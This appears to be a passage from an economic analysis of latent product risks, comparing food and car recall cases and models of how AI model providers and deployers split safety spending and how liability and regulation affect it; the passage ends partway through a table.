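### Two buyers of the same peanuts

In 2008 and 2009, a salmonella outbreak made nearly 700 Americans ill and killed at least nine. Investigators traced it to Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanut products to other food companies. One customer, Kellogg, recalled more than 7 million cases of food, which cost it $65 million to $70 million, according to Supermarket News. Kellogg's chief executive, David Mackay, told Congress that the company had relied on favorable audits of the supplier's Georgia plant in 2007 and 2008.

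Peanut Corporation had paid the auditing firm AIB to carry out those audits. A standard AIB audit cost about $1,000, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*, while a much more thorough one cost $20,000 to $30,000. In 2008 AIB's auditor checked that the Georgia plant had a programme to look for contamination but did not ask to see the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later found that several of the plant's tests that year had been positive for salmonella.

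Nestlé USA sent its own inspectors to the supplier's plants, and *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (Alonso-Zaldivar, 2009) describes the results, which members of Congress released. The inspectors visited the Georgia plant in 2002 and found it filthy, according to the committee's chairman. At the Texas plant in 2006, they found at least 50 dead mice in and around the building and no plan for monitoring pathogens. Nestlé USA declined to buy from the supplier and had no recalls. Each inspection took a day and cost about $1,800, only $800 more than the audit that reassured Kellogg.

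The lesson did not reach every Nestlé company. An affiliate in Puerto Rico recalled ice cream, and another affiliate recalled a nutrition bar.

AIB's president, James Munyon, defended the audit in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009). He pointed out that the auditor had 30 years' experience in the food industry, and that a second firm, NSF Cook & Thurber, had given the Georgia plant 91 out of 100 a month after AIB gave it 910 out of 1,000. State inspectors working for the FDA visited in June 2008 and found that the plant had corrected all objectionable conditions during the visit. Munyon also quoted a former plant manager, who said staff cleaned the plant thoroughly only before the annual audits and let it become a mess again within weeks.

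The auditor's fee seems to have been only part of the problem. NSF's client was reportedly the insurer AIG, not Peanut Corporation, and NSF still gave the company's plant a high mark of 91. According to Supermarket News, that score put the plant in the bottom quarter of all the audits NSF did that year, but a buyer who saw the score without the ranking would have thought the plant was excellent. NSF also asked for the plant's salmonella results but did not receive the positive ones, which the FDA obtained only by invoking a law against bioterrorism.

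Nestlé's inspectors might not have obtained those results either, but the mice and the missing plan were reason enough to refuse.

### What an inspection is worth

Kellogg's loss would have paid for about 36,000 inspections at Nestlé's price. That comparison relies on hindsight, because Kellogg did not know which supplier would fail. If it had 1,000 suppliers, inspecting each of them every year would have cost $1.8 million a year, and the inspections would have paid for themselves if they prevented one such loss every 36 years. Inspecting only the 100 suppliers with the riskiest ingredients would have cost $180,000 a year, which would have been recovered by preventing one such loss every 360 years.

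After the outbreak, Kellogg began auditing suppliers of high-risk ingredients itself. Costco, which already ran its own inspections alongside outside audits, stopped accepting AIB's audits of bakeries.

Companies could therefore have found both dangers at modest cost, and at least one in each industry did so and refused to accept the risk. This suggests that companies can price latent risks in advance. Takata's customers were tempted by a lower price, while Kellogg relied on a certificate. Deployers that rely on a model provider's assurances are in much the same position as Kellogg.

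One company's knowledge of a danger also did little to protect others. Nestlé had no duty to tell Kellogg about the mice, and federal law did not require private inspectors to tell the government about the problems they found. If carmakers received Autoliv's warnings, they could not easily tell whether the warnings were honest, because Autoliv had an obvious interest in discrediting a cheaper rival.

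These two cases are famous failures, so they leave out suppliers that passed a cheap audit and were safe, as well as suppliers that a cautious buyer rejected for no good reason.

### Do investors punish recalls?

Fear of a falling share price might make companies careful even when a cheap component looks profitable. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman tested this idea in an event study, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). Their sample included 116 major recalls by the three largest American carmakers between 1967 and 1981, according to Marcus and Bromiley's *The Rationale for Regulation* (1988). Shareholders lost nearly seven times the direct cost of a recall. If that is right, investors punish carmakers for faulty cars by far more than the cost of repairs.

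Three years later, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly reanalysed the data. Many of the recalls were so close together that one could distort the measured effect of the next. After the researchers corrected some classifications and removed overlapping recalls, 29 remained. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis (Stephan, 2018), compares the two studies' results for the 11 trading days around an announcement. The original study found an average loss of 2.48%, and the reanalysis found 0.31%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only one of the 29 recalls had a clear effect on the company's shares.

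But 29 recalls are too few to be conclusive. If a carmaker's shares moved by about 2% a day for unrelated reasons, the reanalysis would have a margin of error of roughly 2.4 percentage points either way, so a large loss would be hard to distinguish from none. Stephan studied 201 recalls of over 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016 and also found no clear effect. The thesis's figures imply that the average change over the same 11 days was between a loss of 0.4% and a gain of 1%. An average loss of 2.48% is therefore very unlikely for these later recalls, but they don't show what happened in the 1970s.

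*The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) examined 91 major recalls that the Wall Street Journal had not hinted at in the previous year. Share prices fell by 0.64% over the day before and the day of the announcement, close to the 0.81% that Jarrell and Peltzman found over three days. But on the sixth and seventh trading days afterwards, prices rose by 1.11%, more than making up for the initial fall. Jarrell and Peltzman had not looked as far as the sixth day.

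The rebound may mean investors overreact to bad news and then correct themselves, though Bromiley and Marcus also say it could be an anomaly. They found a similar rebound in their earlier study of 119 recalls, but the two samples cover the same companies and years, so the second result adds little independent support.

*Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited* (Govindaraj, Jaggi and Lin, 2004) examines a single large recall, and its findings also fit the overreaction theory. Firestone tyres were recalled after rollover accidents involving the Ford Explorer. Ford and Bridgestone, which owned Firestone, at first lost far more market value than the recall directly cost them. The losses roughly matched near worst-case estimates that included lawsuits and lost sales, and both companies' market value recovered as better information on costs emerged. The recovery does not prove that investors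 were wrong, because they did not yet know the full cost and may have had good reason to fear the worst. Competitors' shares rose, probably because customers could switch to their tyres and cars.

The studies disagree partly because they used different windows and treated overlapping recalls differently. They also measure only how much an announcement surprises investors. If a recall would cost shareholders *C*, and investors already think it has a probability *p* of happening, the share price should fall on the announcement by only

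(1 − *p*)*C*.

Jarrell and Peltzman put *p* at 10%, so the adjustment made little difference. But if investors now treat recalls as routine, as Stephan suggests, share prices may already include the cost of a normal number of them, and a small reaction to a recall would not prove that recalls cost companies little.

A manager would still find it hard to learn caution from the share price. In about 40% of the 91 recalls sampled, the company's shares rose relative to normal when the recall was announced. On 64% of announcement days, the Wall Street Journal also carried other news about the same company. Across all four carmakers, the fall in share prices was statistically clear only in 1977 and 1978. In those years the government was enforcing recalls vigorously, and Chrysler, one of the hardest hit, was close to bankruptcy. The apparent market discipline may therefore have depended on government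 enforcement.

### When a known defect pays

Even a large penalty deters a company only if it is likely enough to happen. Bromiley and Marcus express this as

*G* = *I* − *P* × *C*,

where *G* is the expected gain from selling a defective car, *I* is the extra income from leaving the defect in, *P* is the probability of a recall and *C* is its cost. They applied the formula to the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank had a dangerous fault. Ford had rushed the car to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43, and recalled it in 1978. The figures below are for 1.5 million cars, in millions of 1981 dollars.

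| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not fixing the fuel tank | 16.5 | 34.5 |
| Gained by launching sooner | 12.4 | 20.1 |
| Cost of legal claims | −23.6 | −33.6 |
| Extra income from the defect (*I*) | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| Direct cost of a recall (*C*) | 33.8 | 150.8 |
| Recall probability that removes the gain | 16% | 14% |

On these estimates, the legal claims alone would not have made the defect unprofitable. A company would have profited from the defect if it put the chance of a recall below about one in seven. If *C* is the average fall in share price instead of the direct cost, a recall would have cost Ford's shareholders about $27 million. The probability of a recall would then have to exceed 20% on the low estimate of income, or 79% on the high one, for the defect to be unprofitable.

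The actual probability seems to have been low. Between 1981 and 1987, only 7 of 29 requests by the American regulator for recalls of domestic vehicles led to any recall. Many defects presumably never prompted a request. The table shows how a defect can be profitable despite lawsuits and a recall programme, but not what Ford's managers believed, because it uses costs that researchers estimated afterwards. The same calculation applies to a deployer, where *P* is the chance that somebody traces a harm to its AI system and makes it pay.

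### Learning from a recall

Carmakers seem to become more careful after a large recall. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert studied 459 yearly observations of 27 makes of car in the United States from 1995 to 2011. When a make recalled more cars relative to its sales, it tended to have fewer recalls and fewer injuries from vehicle faults two years later.

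Some of the fall in injuries could be because recalls repair dangerous cars. But new cars from the same makes also had fewer problems in the year after a large recall, including models the recall had not covered. This suggests the companies improved how they designed or built cars.

If the results use the same units as the study's summary figures, the improvement was small. A make that recalled an extra year's worth of sales would then have about 0.9 fewer injuries per million cars sold, against an average of 70, and about 0.07 fewer recalls a year, against an average of seven. At that rate, a company that relies on recalls to become more careful would improve slowly.

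Car brands whose vehicles shared more parts, factories and designs improved more after recalls, perhaps because they could apply one lesson to many cars. Brands that customers already rated highly improved less. If the same is true of AI, deployers that use one model throughout their business may learn more from a failure than those with a separate system in each department, and well-known companies may be the most likely to dismiss a failure as a fluke.

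Kalaignanam and colleagues also explain why a company might improve only after a recall. A company with no failures can become overconfident and ignore signs of trouble, and it always has an incentive to cut costs but not always to improve reliability. This explanation closely matches the claim about deployers, but the study did not measure managers' confidence or safety spending.

### Waiting for another company to go first

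Investors' reactions can also encourage companies to delay bad news. *Hiding in the Herd* analysed 3,117 American car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% of them came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included about eight recalls after the first. The share-price penalty for the first recall was up to 67% larger than for later ones, and it increased with the time since the previous cluster.

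A carmaker with a recall ready can therefore benefit from waiting until a rival announces one. Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, says that carmakers may time their recalls consciously or unconsciously. Some clusters of recalls could have an innocent cause, such as several carmakers discovering that they bought the same faulty part.

However, *Recall campaign timing* (2025), which used recalls from 2010 to 2015, found that the advantage of recalling after competitors diminishes, and that going first has some benefits for sales. Drivers bear the risk for as long as a company waits. If companies are penalized when they announce a recall, they have a reason to avoid being noticed as well as to avoid defects. AI companies could respond the same way if customers or investors punished whoever first admitted to a fault that many models share.

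### When a customer's recall hurts the supplier

Investors also mark down suppliers' shares when a large customer announces a recall. In *Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain*, Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues (2025) studied 27 recalls from 2010 to 2016, each of at least a million vehicles. They matched the carmakers with 46 listed suppliers, giving 896 supplier-recall pairs. On the day of the announcement, suppliers' shares fell an average of 0.40% relative to their expected price.

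The study left out recalls that the media or the regulator had blamed on a supplier's part, such as Takata's. The remaining suppliers lost value because investors expected the carmaker to buy less from them, whether or not they were at fault. Suppliers that depended more on the carmaker for revenue lost more. The average loss is somewhat uncertain because the 896 pairs come from only 27 recalls, and the fall was no longer statistically significant over the three days around the announcement.

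A model provider could suffer in the same way if a large deployer had a scandal and cut back its use of AI. That would give the provider some reason to care how its customers use the model, even where its contracts protect it from their legal claims. But the loss would be a poor guide to behaviour if it also fell on providers whose models had worked properly. Li, Bapuji and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Spillover of Product Recalls*, distinguish between the cash a supplier loses and the damage to how others see it. A model provider could suffer the second even if the deployer kept paying its bills.

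### Fixing an AI system that is already in use

Recalls of software and AI-enabled products are the closest direct evidence for AI, and they show how much faster a central fix can be. In December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes because their software wrongly predicted how it would move while being towed. Waymo updated its whole fleet within about a month and later filed a formal recall. The collisions also show that identical software can repeat a mistake before anyone has time to react.

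Ordinary car recalls depend on the owner bringing the car in. About one in five American vehicles has an unrepaired recall, according to figures from the vehicle-history company Carfax reported by CollisionWeek (2026). Among the taxis and rideshare vehicles Carfax checked, the share was about 27%. Manufacturers must repair recalled cars for free, but taxi drivers and fleets earn their living from their cars and apparently put up with a known danger to avoid losing time on the road. By contrast, a provider that hosts its own AI model can replace it without waiting for thousands of deployers to act.

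Companies may also face a smaller penalty for defects that are quick to fix. Pupovac and colleagues found that suppliers' shares fell less after software recalls, probably because investors expect such recalls to be cheap. Carmakers still face recalls over AI-like safety features. In June 2026 Hyundai announced a recall of more than 80,000 vehicles in Canada over their collision-avoidance software. Akros' *Catalyst Event* (2026), a notice from an index provider, forecast that the recall would move Hyundai's share price by 1%.

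A fix that is delivered quickly may not work. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them an update over the internet to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers attentive while they use Autopilot. Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

Faults in medical devices can also get past a regulator's review. In a 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum, Lee and colleagues examined about 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised, and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. Hospitals that bought the devices early were therefore helping to discover their faults. However, a recall of an AI-enabled device may not involve its AI, and it is hard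 to judge whether 60 out of 950 is high without a similar group of conventional devices for comparison.

It is also harder to tell when an AI model is defective. An airbag inflator that sprays metal at the driver has plainly failed. American law requires a recall only when a defect creates an "unreasonable" risk, and Marcus and Bromiley point out that even for cars this usually means repeated failures and major injuries. If a chatbot exposes one passport in 200 million conversations, the provider could argue that the model works as well as other such models. Deployers can't settle the question with a physical inspection, and without a recognised measure of safety they face the lemons problem when they choose a replacement.

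Faults in physical parts have been difficult to trace. More than ten years after the first inflator rupture, Takata could not identify the root cause. In 2011 Honda recalled 833,277 cars because it could not account for about 2,400 replacement inflators, or roughly 350 cars for every suspect part. A model provider should find it easier to work out which customers used a faulty version, but it may not know what the model did inside each customer's business.

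A provider can also fix a fault centrally without telling anyone, whereas carmakers have to notify owners. After such a fix, the travel agency is safer but has no reason to check whether the fault had already exposed its customers' passports. Investors have no announcement to react to, and other providers don't find out that their models might share the fault.

These advantages of central control don't apply to models that deployers download and run on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each deployer has to install it, test it and pay for any disruption. Some would probably put it off, as the taxi drivers did.

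## How safety spending divides between model provider and deployers

A model provider can correct a fault for all its customers at once, which is a reason for it to pay for safety, but deployers know more about their own customers. Either side may spend less if it expects the other to spend more. Several researchers have modelled how the two divide the cost. Their results show when deployers might spend too little, but don't support the claim that they always do.

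### One provider and many competing agencies

In Tsoy's model of competing travel agencies, a single provider first decides how much safety training to give its AI model. It then negotiates an access fee with each agency. Each agency decides how much training to add with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. The provider and the agencies all maximise profit and correctly foresee the later steps. Only the agencies pay for accidents, so the provider gains from safety only through its fees.

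The amount of training that each agency buys is

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The values in the table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| k* | Training examples that each agency buys | 75 |
| n | The provider's training examples, counted so that 1 means no extra training | 625 |
| ρ | How well the provider's examples carry over to an agency's work, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
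| k_m | The total training an agency wants, measured in examples of its own | 100 |
| β | How quickly accidents become rarer as training increases | 1 |
| b | The accident cost per booking that training can reduce | $1 |
| A | The profit an agency loses for each $1 rise in its cost per booking | $1 million |
| λ | The price of one of the agency's examples | $100 |

With 100 examples, accidents cost the agency one cent per booking, or $10,000 in profit. Another example would cost $100 and save about the same amount, so the agency stops at 100.

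The provider's examples are less useful to the agency because they do not come from the agency's customers. With ρ at 0.5, 625 of them are equivalent to only 25 of the agency's, so the agency buys the other 75. If the provider used 2,500 examples, equivalent to 50 of the agency's, the agency would buy 50 and the total would still be 100. The provider's precaution displaces the agency's until the provider supplies the equivalent of all 100, and further spending by the provider makes the chatbot safer only after that point.

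### Why the provider may spend too little

Suppose 100 agencies use the AI model, and the provider also pays $100 per example. Going from 625 examples to 2,500 would cost the provider $187,500. Each agency would then need 25 fewer examples, which would save the agencies $250,000 in total, so the industry would gain $62,500 overall.

The provider still stops at 625, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a fixed subscription, the provider collects half of the $250,000, which is less than it would have to spend. The agencies would be better off making up the difference together, but each negotiates alone. A fee per unit of text makes the problem worse because it raises the cost of every booking, which makes the agency less competitive and leaves less profit for the provider to share. Tsoy therefore finds that providers invest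 more in safety when they charge subscriptions.

In this example, the provider's low spending makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it, because the agencies make up the difference. If the provider instead served 1,000 agencies of the same size, it would buy about 18,400 examples, worth about 136 of an agency's own, and the agencies would buy none. If that were still less than the industry needs, nobody would make up the shortfall.

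Real deployers can choose between several providers. Tsoy argues that if switching is costly, this competition would lower providers' fees but leave safety spending the same.

### Why competing deployers may spend more than their industry wants

A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which helps it take bookings from its rivals. The agency gains from those bookings, but the industry as a whole does not, because the rivals lose them. Competing agencies therefore buy more training than would maximise their combined profit.

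Tsoy measures how similar companies' services are on a scale from 0 to 1. With five agencies, a similarity of 0.8 and β at 1, the formulas imply that each agency wants 91% more training than would maximise industry profit. This theoretical result cannot show what real agencies do, but it counts against the idea that companies under competitive pressure will always cut safety first.

Companies can spend more on safety than is best for the industry and still spend too little for society. Tsoy also calculates how much training would maximise market welfare, which is the companies' profits plus customers' benefits from the service. By that measure the five agencies buy about 9% too much, but the measure leaves out any harm that customers suffer without compensation. In the earlier breach example, the agency paid $8 million and other people bore four times as much, $32 million. If training could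 eventually remove all of the uncompensated harm, an extension of Tsoy's model implies that at this ratio the agencies should buy nearly twice as much training as they do.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make chatbots safer either. At the same similarity of 0.8, going from two agencies to five reduces the training each one wants by about 20%, because each has fewer bookings to save money on.

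*Some Simple Economics of AGI* reaches the opposite conclusion, that deployers check their AI systems too little. It assumes that one deployer's checks also produce tools, precedents and safety knowledge that help everyone else, so the deployer pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. In Tsoy's model, an agency's training improves only its own chatbot and puts its rivals at a disadvantage. Both assumptions can be true, but of different precautions. An agency that trains its chatbot on its own refund disputes gains an advantage, but if it finds and publishes a way to stop passport leaks, its rivals benefit too.

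### When deployers underestimate the cost of accidents

Tsoy assumes that agencies know what accidents will cost them, but managers who have never experienced a serious failure may not. If they act on a tenth of the true penalty, *b* is 10 cents instead of $1. With β at 1, k_m is proportional to the square root of *b*, so it falls by about 68%, from 100 to 32. The provider still supplies the equivalent of 25 examples, so each agency buys about 7 instead of 75. Each agency saves $6,800 on training but loses $21,600 more to accidents.

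This also changes what happens when a regulator sets a minimum for the provider.

| Provider's training | Worth to each agency | Total if agencies judge correctly | Total if they act on a tenth of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 examples, no minimum | 25 | 100 | 32 |
| Minimum of 2,500 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Minimum of 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Minimum of 22,500 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

If agencies judge the risk correctly, a minimum of 2,500 only replaces their own spending. It saves the industry $62,500, which may justify it, but it doesn't make any chatbot safer. If agencies neglect the risk, the same minimum raises total training from 32 to 50. The case for regulating the provider is therefore stronger if deployers do neglect latent risks.

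Such a rule is also harder for the provider to afford when agencies neglect the risk, because they will not pay much more for a safer model. Meeting a minimum of 10,000 would cost the provider another $937,500. The provider would recover $375,000 of that through higher fees if agencies judged the risk correctly, but only about $141,000 if they acted on a tenth of the penalty. A provider whose other profits did not cover the remaining cost would leave the market.

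A regulator could instead set a minimum for the finished chatbots. If it required a total of 80 examples, neglectful agencies would each have to buy 55, while agencies that already wanted 100 would change nothing. Tsoy assumes that the regulator enforces either rule perfectly, which is less plausible for 100 agencies than for one provider.

In Tsoy's model, shifting some of the liability for accidents to the provider would not change safety, because the provider would add the cost to its fees. But this result requires the provider and the agencies to foresee the same costs. If only the agencies underestimated accidents, a provider that shared the liability would have reason to pay for training that the agencies undervalued.

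Some evidence suggests that companies building on other firms' AI models rely heavily on the provider's safety work. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, many developers focus on the safety of the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent they have built on it. That study, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries. These developers may be sensibly avoiding repeating the provider's work, neglecting their own part, or doing the work without publishing it. Relying on the provider is riskiest where its training carries over poorly, which may be true of rules about which customer's passport a chatbot can open.

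### How a weak rule for deployers can backfire

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for deployers never reduces safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a standard can reduce safety under different assumptions.

Their simplest model has one provider and one deployer. The provider raises the safety of a product from zero to *s*, and the deployer then raises it to *S*. Revenue is proportional to the final safety level, and the two companies agree how to share it before either of them invests. Each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, and the other constants are all 1, the provider earns

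*S*/2 − *s*²

and the deployer earns

*S*/2 − (*S* − *s*)².

Without regulation, the provider and the deployer each add 0.25 to the product's safety level, bringing it to 0.50. Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach at least 0.49. The provider can stop investing, because it knows the deployer will have to do the work to sell the product. The deployer complies because it still makes a tiny profit. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule, and the provider earns more.

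| | No rule | Deployer must reach 0.49 | Deployer must reach 0.38 | Provider must reach 0.5 and deployer 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by provider | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Provider's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.190 | 0.250 |
| Deployer's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces final safety, and the lowest of these reduces it most. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the companies negotiate their shares after learning of the rule. The provider's share rises from 50% to about 88%, and it cuts its contribution only from 0.25 to 0.245. Final safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

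The paper proves that in this kind of model, there is always a weak safety minimum that backfires if both companies receive part of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level never backfires, but a regulator would need to know that level to set one.

The last column of the table shows that rules for both companies can make the product safer and both of them richer. An informal promise could not achieve this, because once the provider had raised safety to 0.5, the deployer would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. The provider would expect this and invest less to begin with. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

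Tsoy's model avoids the backfiring result partly because the provider negotiates its fees after training the AI model. If the provider skimps on training, the agencies have to spend more on it themselves and will pay less for access. In the other model, the provider's share of revenue is already fixed, so it doesn't bear the deployer's extra costs.

The two models also differ in how a deployer responds when the provider spends less. Tsoy's agencies pay the same price for every example, so they make up any shortfall from the provider, up to k_m. They would do this without any rule, so a minimum below k_m doesn't give the provider a new opportunity to cut back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further improvement costs the deployer more than the last. Without the rule, the deployer adds 0.25 whatever the provider does, and it adds more only when the rule requires it.

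Tsoy's order of events seems closer to a travel agency signing up for an AI model already on sale. The backfiring result is more concerning when a provider and a deployer agree to share revenue before developing a product together.

### When a partner's failure can reach the deployer

Deployers also depend on one another. If a travel agency's AI agent can exchange customer records with a hotel chain's agent, an attacker who gets into either system may be able to reach the other. This makes the agency's own precautions less effective.

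*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyses this problem using airlines that transfer luggage to each other. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from an airline that does no screening. The paper's numbers apply equally well to the agency and the hotel chain. Without a precaution, each has a 10% chance of a $1,000 loss that starts in its own system. The precaution costs $95 and eliminates that risk. An unprotected partner adds a 20% chance of the same loss, which can happen only once. The table shows the agency's expected cost, including the precaution.

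| | Hotel chain takes the precaution | Hotel chain does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agency takes the precaution | $95 | $295 |
| Agency does not | $100 | $280 |

If the hotel chain is protected, the precaution saves the agency $100 in expected losses, so it is worth its $95 price. If the hotel chain is unprotected, the precaution saves the agency only $80, because in a fifth of the cases where it would have helped, the loss would have come from the hotel chain anyway. The agency is then better off without it. The hotel chain faces the same choice, so both companies may pay $95, or both may go unprotected at an expected cost of $280 each. Both outcomes are stable because neither company can do better by changing its decision alone.

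An agency can underspend in this way even if it knows all the probabilities and bears all its own losses instead of pushing them onto customers. It can still turn down a precaution that would leave both companies better off if they both took it.

The problem gets worse when one company's failure can spread to many others. Suppose the agency has nine unprotected partners. In the airline case, where a dangerous bag can reach only one other airline, the precaution is still worth about $82. In a computer network, where each compromised partner has a 20% chance of infecting the agency, it is worth only about $13. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same mechanism in a theorem about underinvestment in security when AI agents operate in finance.

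Interdependence also changes how a deployer responds to a safer provider. In Tsoy's model, the provider's training replaces the agency's, much as a person has less reason to get a flu vaccine when everyone else is vaccinated. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, by contrast, one company's precaution makes the other's more valuable. If the provider is the partner whose failures can reach the agency, a rule that made the provider safer would raise the value of the agency's precaution from $80 to $100. The agency would then buy the precaution, so the rule would increase the agency's spending.

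A small incentive can be enough to move both companies to the better outcome. A tax of just over $15 on unprotected companies would make the precaution worthwhile for each company, whatever the other did. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that a trade association could have its members refuse bags from airlines that do no screening. An agency could similarly refuse to connect its systems to an unprotected partner. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) extends the analysis and gives conditions under which a change by some companies leads the rest to follow.

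In laboratory experiments, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2007), in *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that people's decisions to invest in protection depended on whether losses were random, and even more on whether they could learn what their counterpart had chosen. A deployer may have no way to find out whether its partners restrict what their AI agents can do.

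### Rare disasters and missing data

Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks. A $40 million passport breach may depend on one overlooked permission that extra training would not fix, and the formula for k_m does not cover how much to spend on finding it.

Fee negotiation also works only if agencies can tell how much the provider has spent on safety. For rare failures they usually cannot, so the lemons problem would make the provider's incentive to spend weaker than Tsoy's calculations suggest, and neglectful or poorly informed agencies might not make up the difference.

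Nobody has fitted any of these models to data on real AI deployers, so it is unclear how much of deployers' safety spending a safer provider would displace. Researchers could track how that spending changes after a provider makes an AI model measurably safer. Tsoy's model predicts that deployers will spend less on their own safety training, while Kunreuther and Heal's suggests that some will start paying for precautions they had turned down. A comparison would need to separate spending on safety training from spending on other precautions, since an agency might cut back on training its chatbot and tighten access to its passport records in the same month.

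## Market pressure compared with rules for model providers

A government that thinks companies neglect latent risks can make them pay for harm after it occurs or require specific precautions beforehand. The first approach leaves decisions about precautions to the market, because each company weighs the amount it expects to pay for harm against the cost of avoiding it. Rules can apply to model providers, deployers or both. Economists worked out most of the arguments for each approach decades ago, with factories, drugs and toxic waste in mind.

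### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) gave four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does. It works badly when they could not pay for the harm, or when they would probably escape a lawsuit. The fourth consideration, administrative cost, favors liability because courts act only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator also has to check companies that would never have had an accident.

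A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), expresses the second and third considerations in a formula. A company that spends *x* on precaution expects to pay

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *h* is the harm, *y* is the company's assets and *q* is the chance that someone sues. If *q* is 1 and the company can pay for all the harm, its cost is the same as society's and it takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. The travel agency that would pay only $8 million after a $40 million breach behaves like a company with ample assets and a *q* of 20%.

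A regulator can require more care, but it does not know how much harm each company could do. In Shavell's model, it therefore sets one standard for all of them, which suits a company of average danger. Safer companies then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

In the paper's numerical example, the possible harm is spread evenly across companies from $10,000 to $100,000. If regulation is used alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on precaution.

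| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard if used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, combining regulation and liability works better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard, which wastes less money at the safest companies, because the threat of lawsuits makes more dangerous companies do more than the standard requires. In the last row, that threat is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing.

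A uniform rule can waste a lot of money. Suppose that a breach would do $40 million of harm at half of 1,000 travel agencies and $10 million at the rest. As before, a $60,000 precaution halves a yearly chance of 0.5%. It prevents an expected $100,000 of harm a year at each agency in the first group, but only $25,000 at each agency in the second. Requiring every agency to buy it would produce a net gain of $20 million a year in the first group and a net loss of $17.5 million in the second. If fewer than about 47% of the agencies were in the first group, the rule would cost more than it saved. A regulator could avoid most of the waste by applying the rule only to chatbots that can open passport records, since anyone who inspects the system can see whether it has that access.

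### When nobody knows what a court will require

Negligence law can fail even if every victim sues and every company can pay. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) considers companies that do not know how much care a court will expect of them.

Suppose the travel agency would owe the full $40 million if a court found it negligent. The agency thinks it would lose half the time without the precaution and 45% of the time with it. Its expected cost is 50% of $200,000, or $100,000 a year, if it skips the precaution, and $60,000 plus 45% of $100,000, or $105,000 a year, if it buys it. The agency therefore skips a precaution that would save society a net $40,000 a year.

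A little uncertainty can instead lead the agency to spend more than the risk justifies, if some extra spending would make it much less likely to lose in court. In a 1987 working paper, Kolstad and colleagues showed that a legal minimum always increases precaution in their model, so it helps when companies take too little precaution and makes things worse when they already take too much.

Even a very low minimum can lead an agency to take more precaution than the rule requires. Suppose a regulator requires one basic step that costs almost nothing, and the agency concludes that no court will accept less. The agency then stops counting the half of cases in which a court would have accepted no precaution at all. Its chance of losing doubles, to 100% if it takes only the basic step and 90% if it buys the full precaution. Taking only the basic step now costs the agency $200,000 a year, while buying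 the full precaution costs $150,000, so it buys the full precaution.

Combining liability with safety regulation works only if courts can require more than the regulator did. If obeying the rule were a complete defence, anyone who obeyed it would have no legal reason to go beyond the minimum. The original argument for the combination also had a gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) closed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* by adding one mild assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes another argument for using both, based on deaths and serious injuries, for which money cannot fully compensate the victim.

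The 1987 paper gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that companies could not guess what courts would expect. AI deployers seem to be in a similar position. Moffatt's case established that an airline must take reasonable care over its chatbot, but not how many test conversations that requires.

### Which approach suits which harm

The four considerations lead to different answers for the three kinds of harm that a travel chatbot might do.

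| | Frequent, visible errors | Diffuse or delayed harms | Tail risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most | The deployer | Whoever tests for the harm | The provider in part, often nobody |
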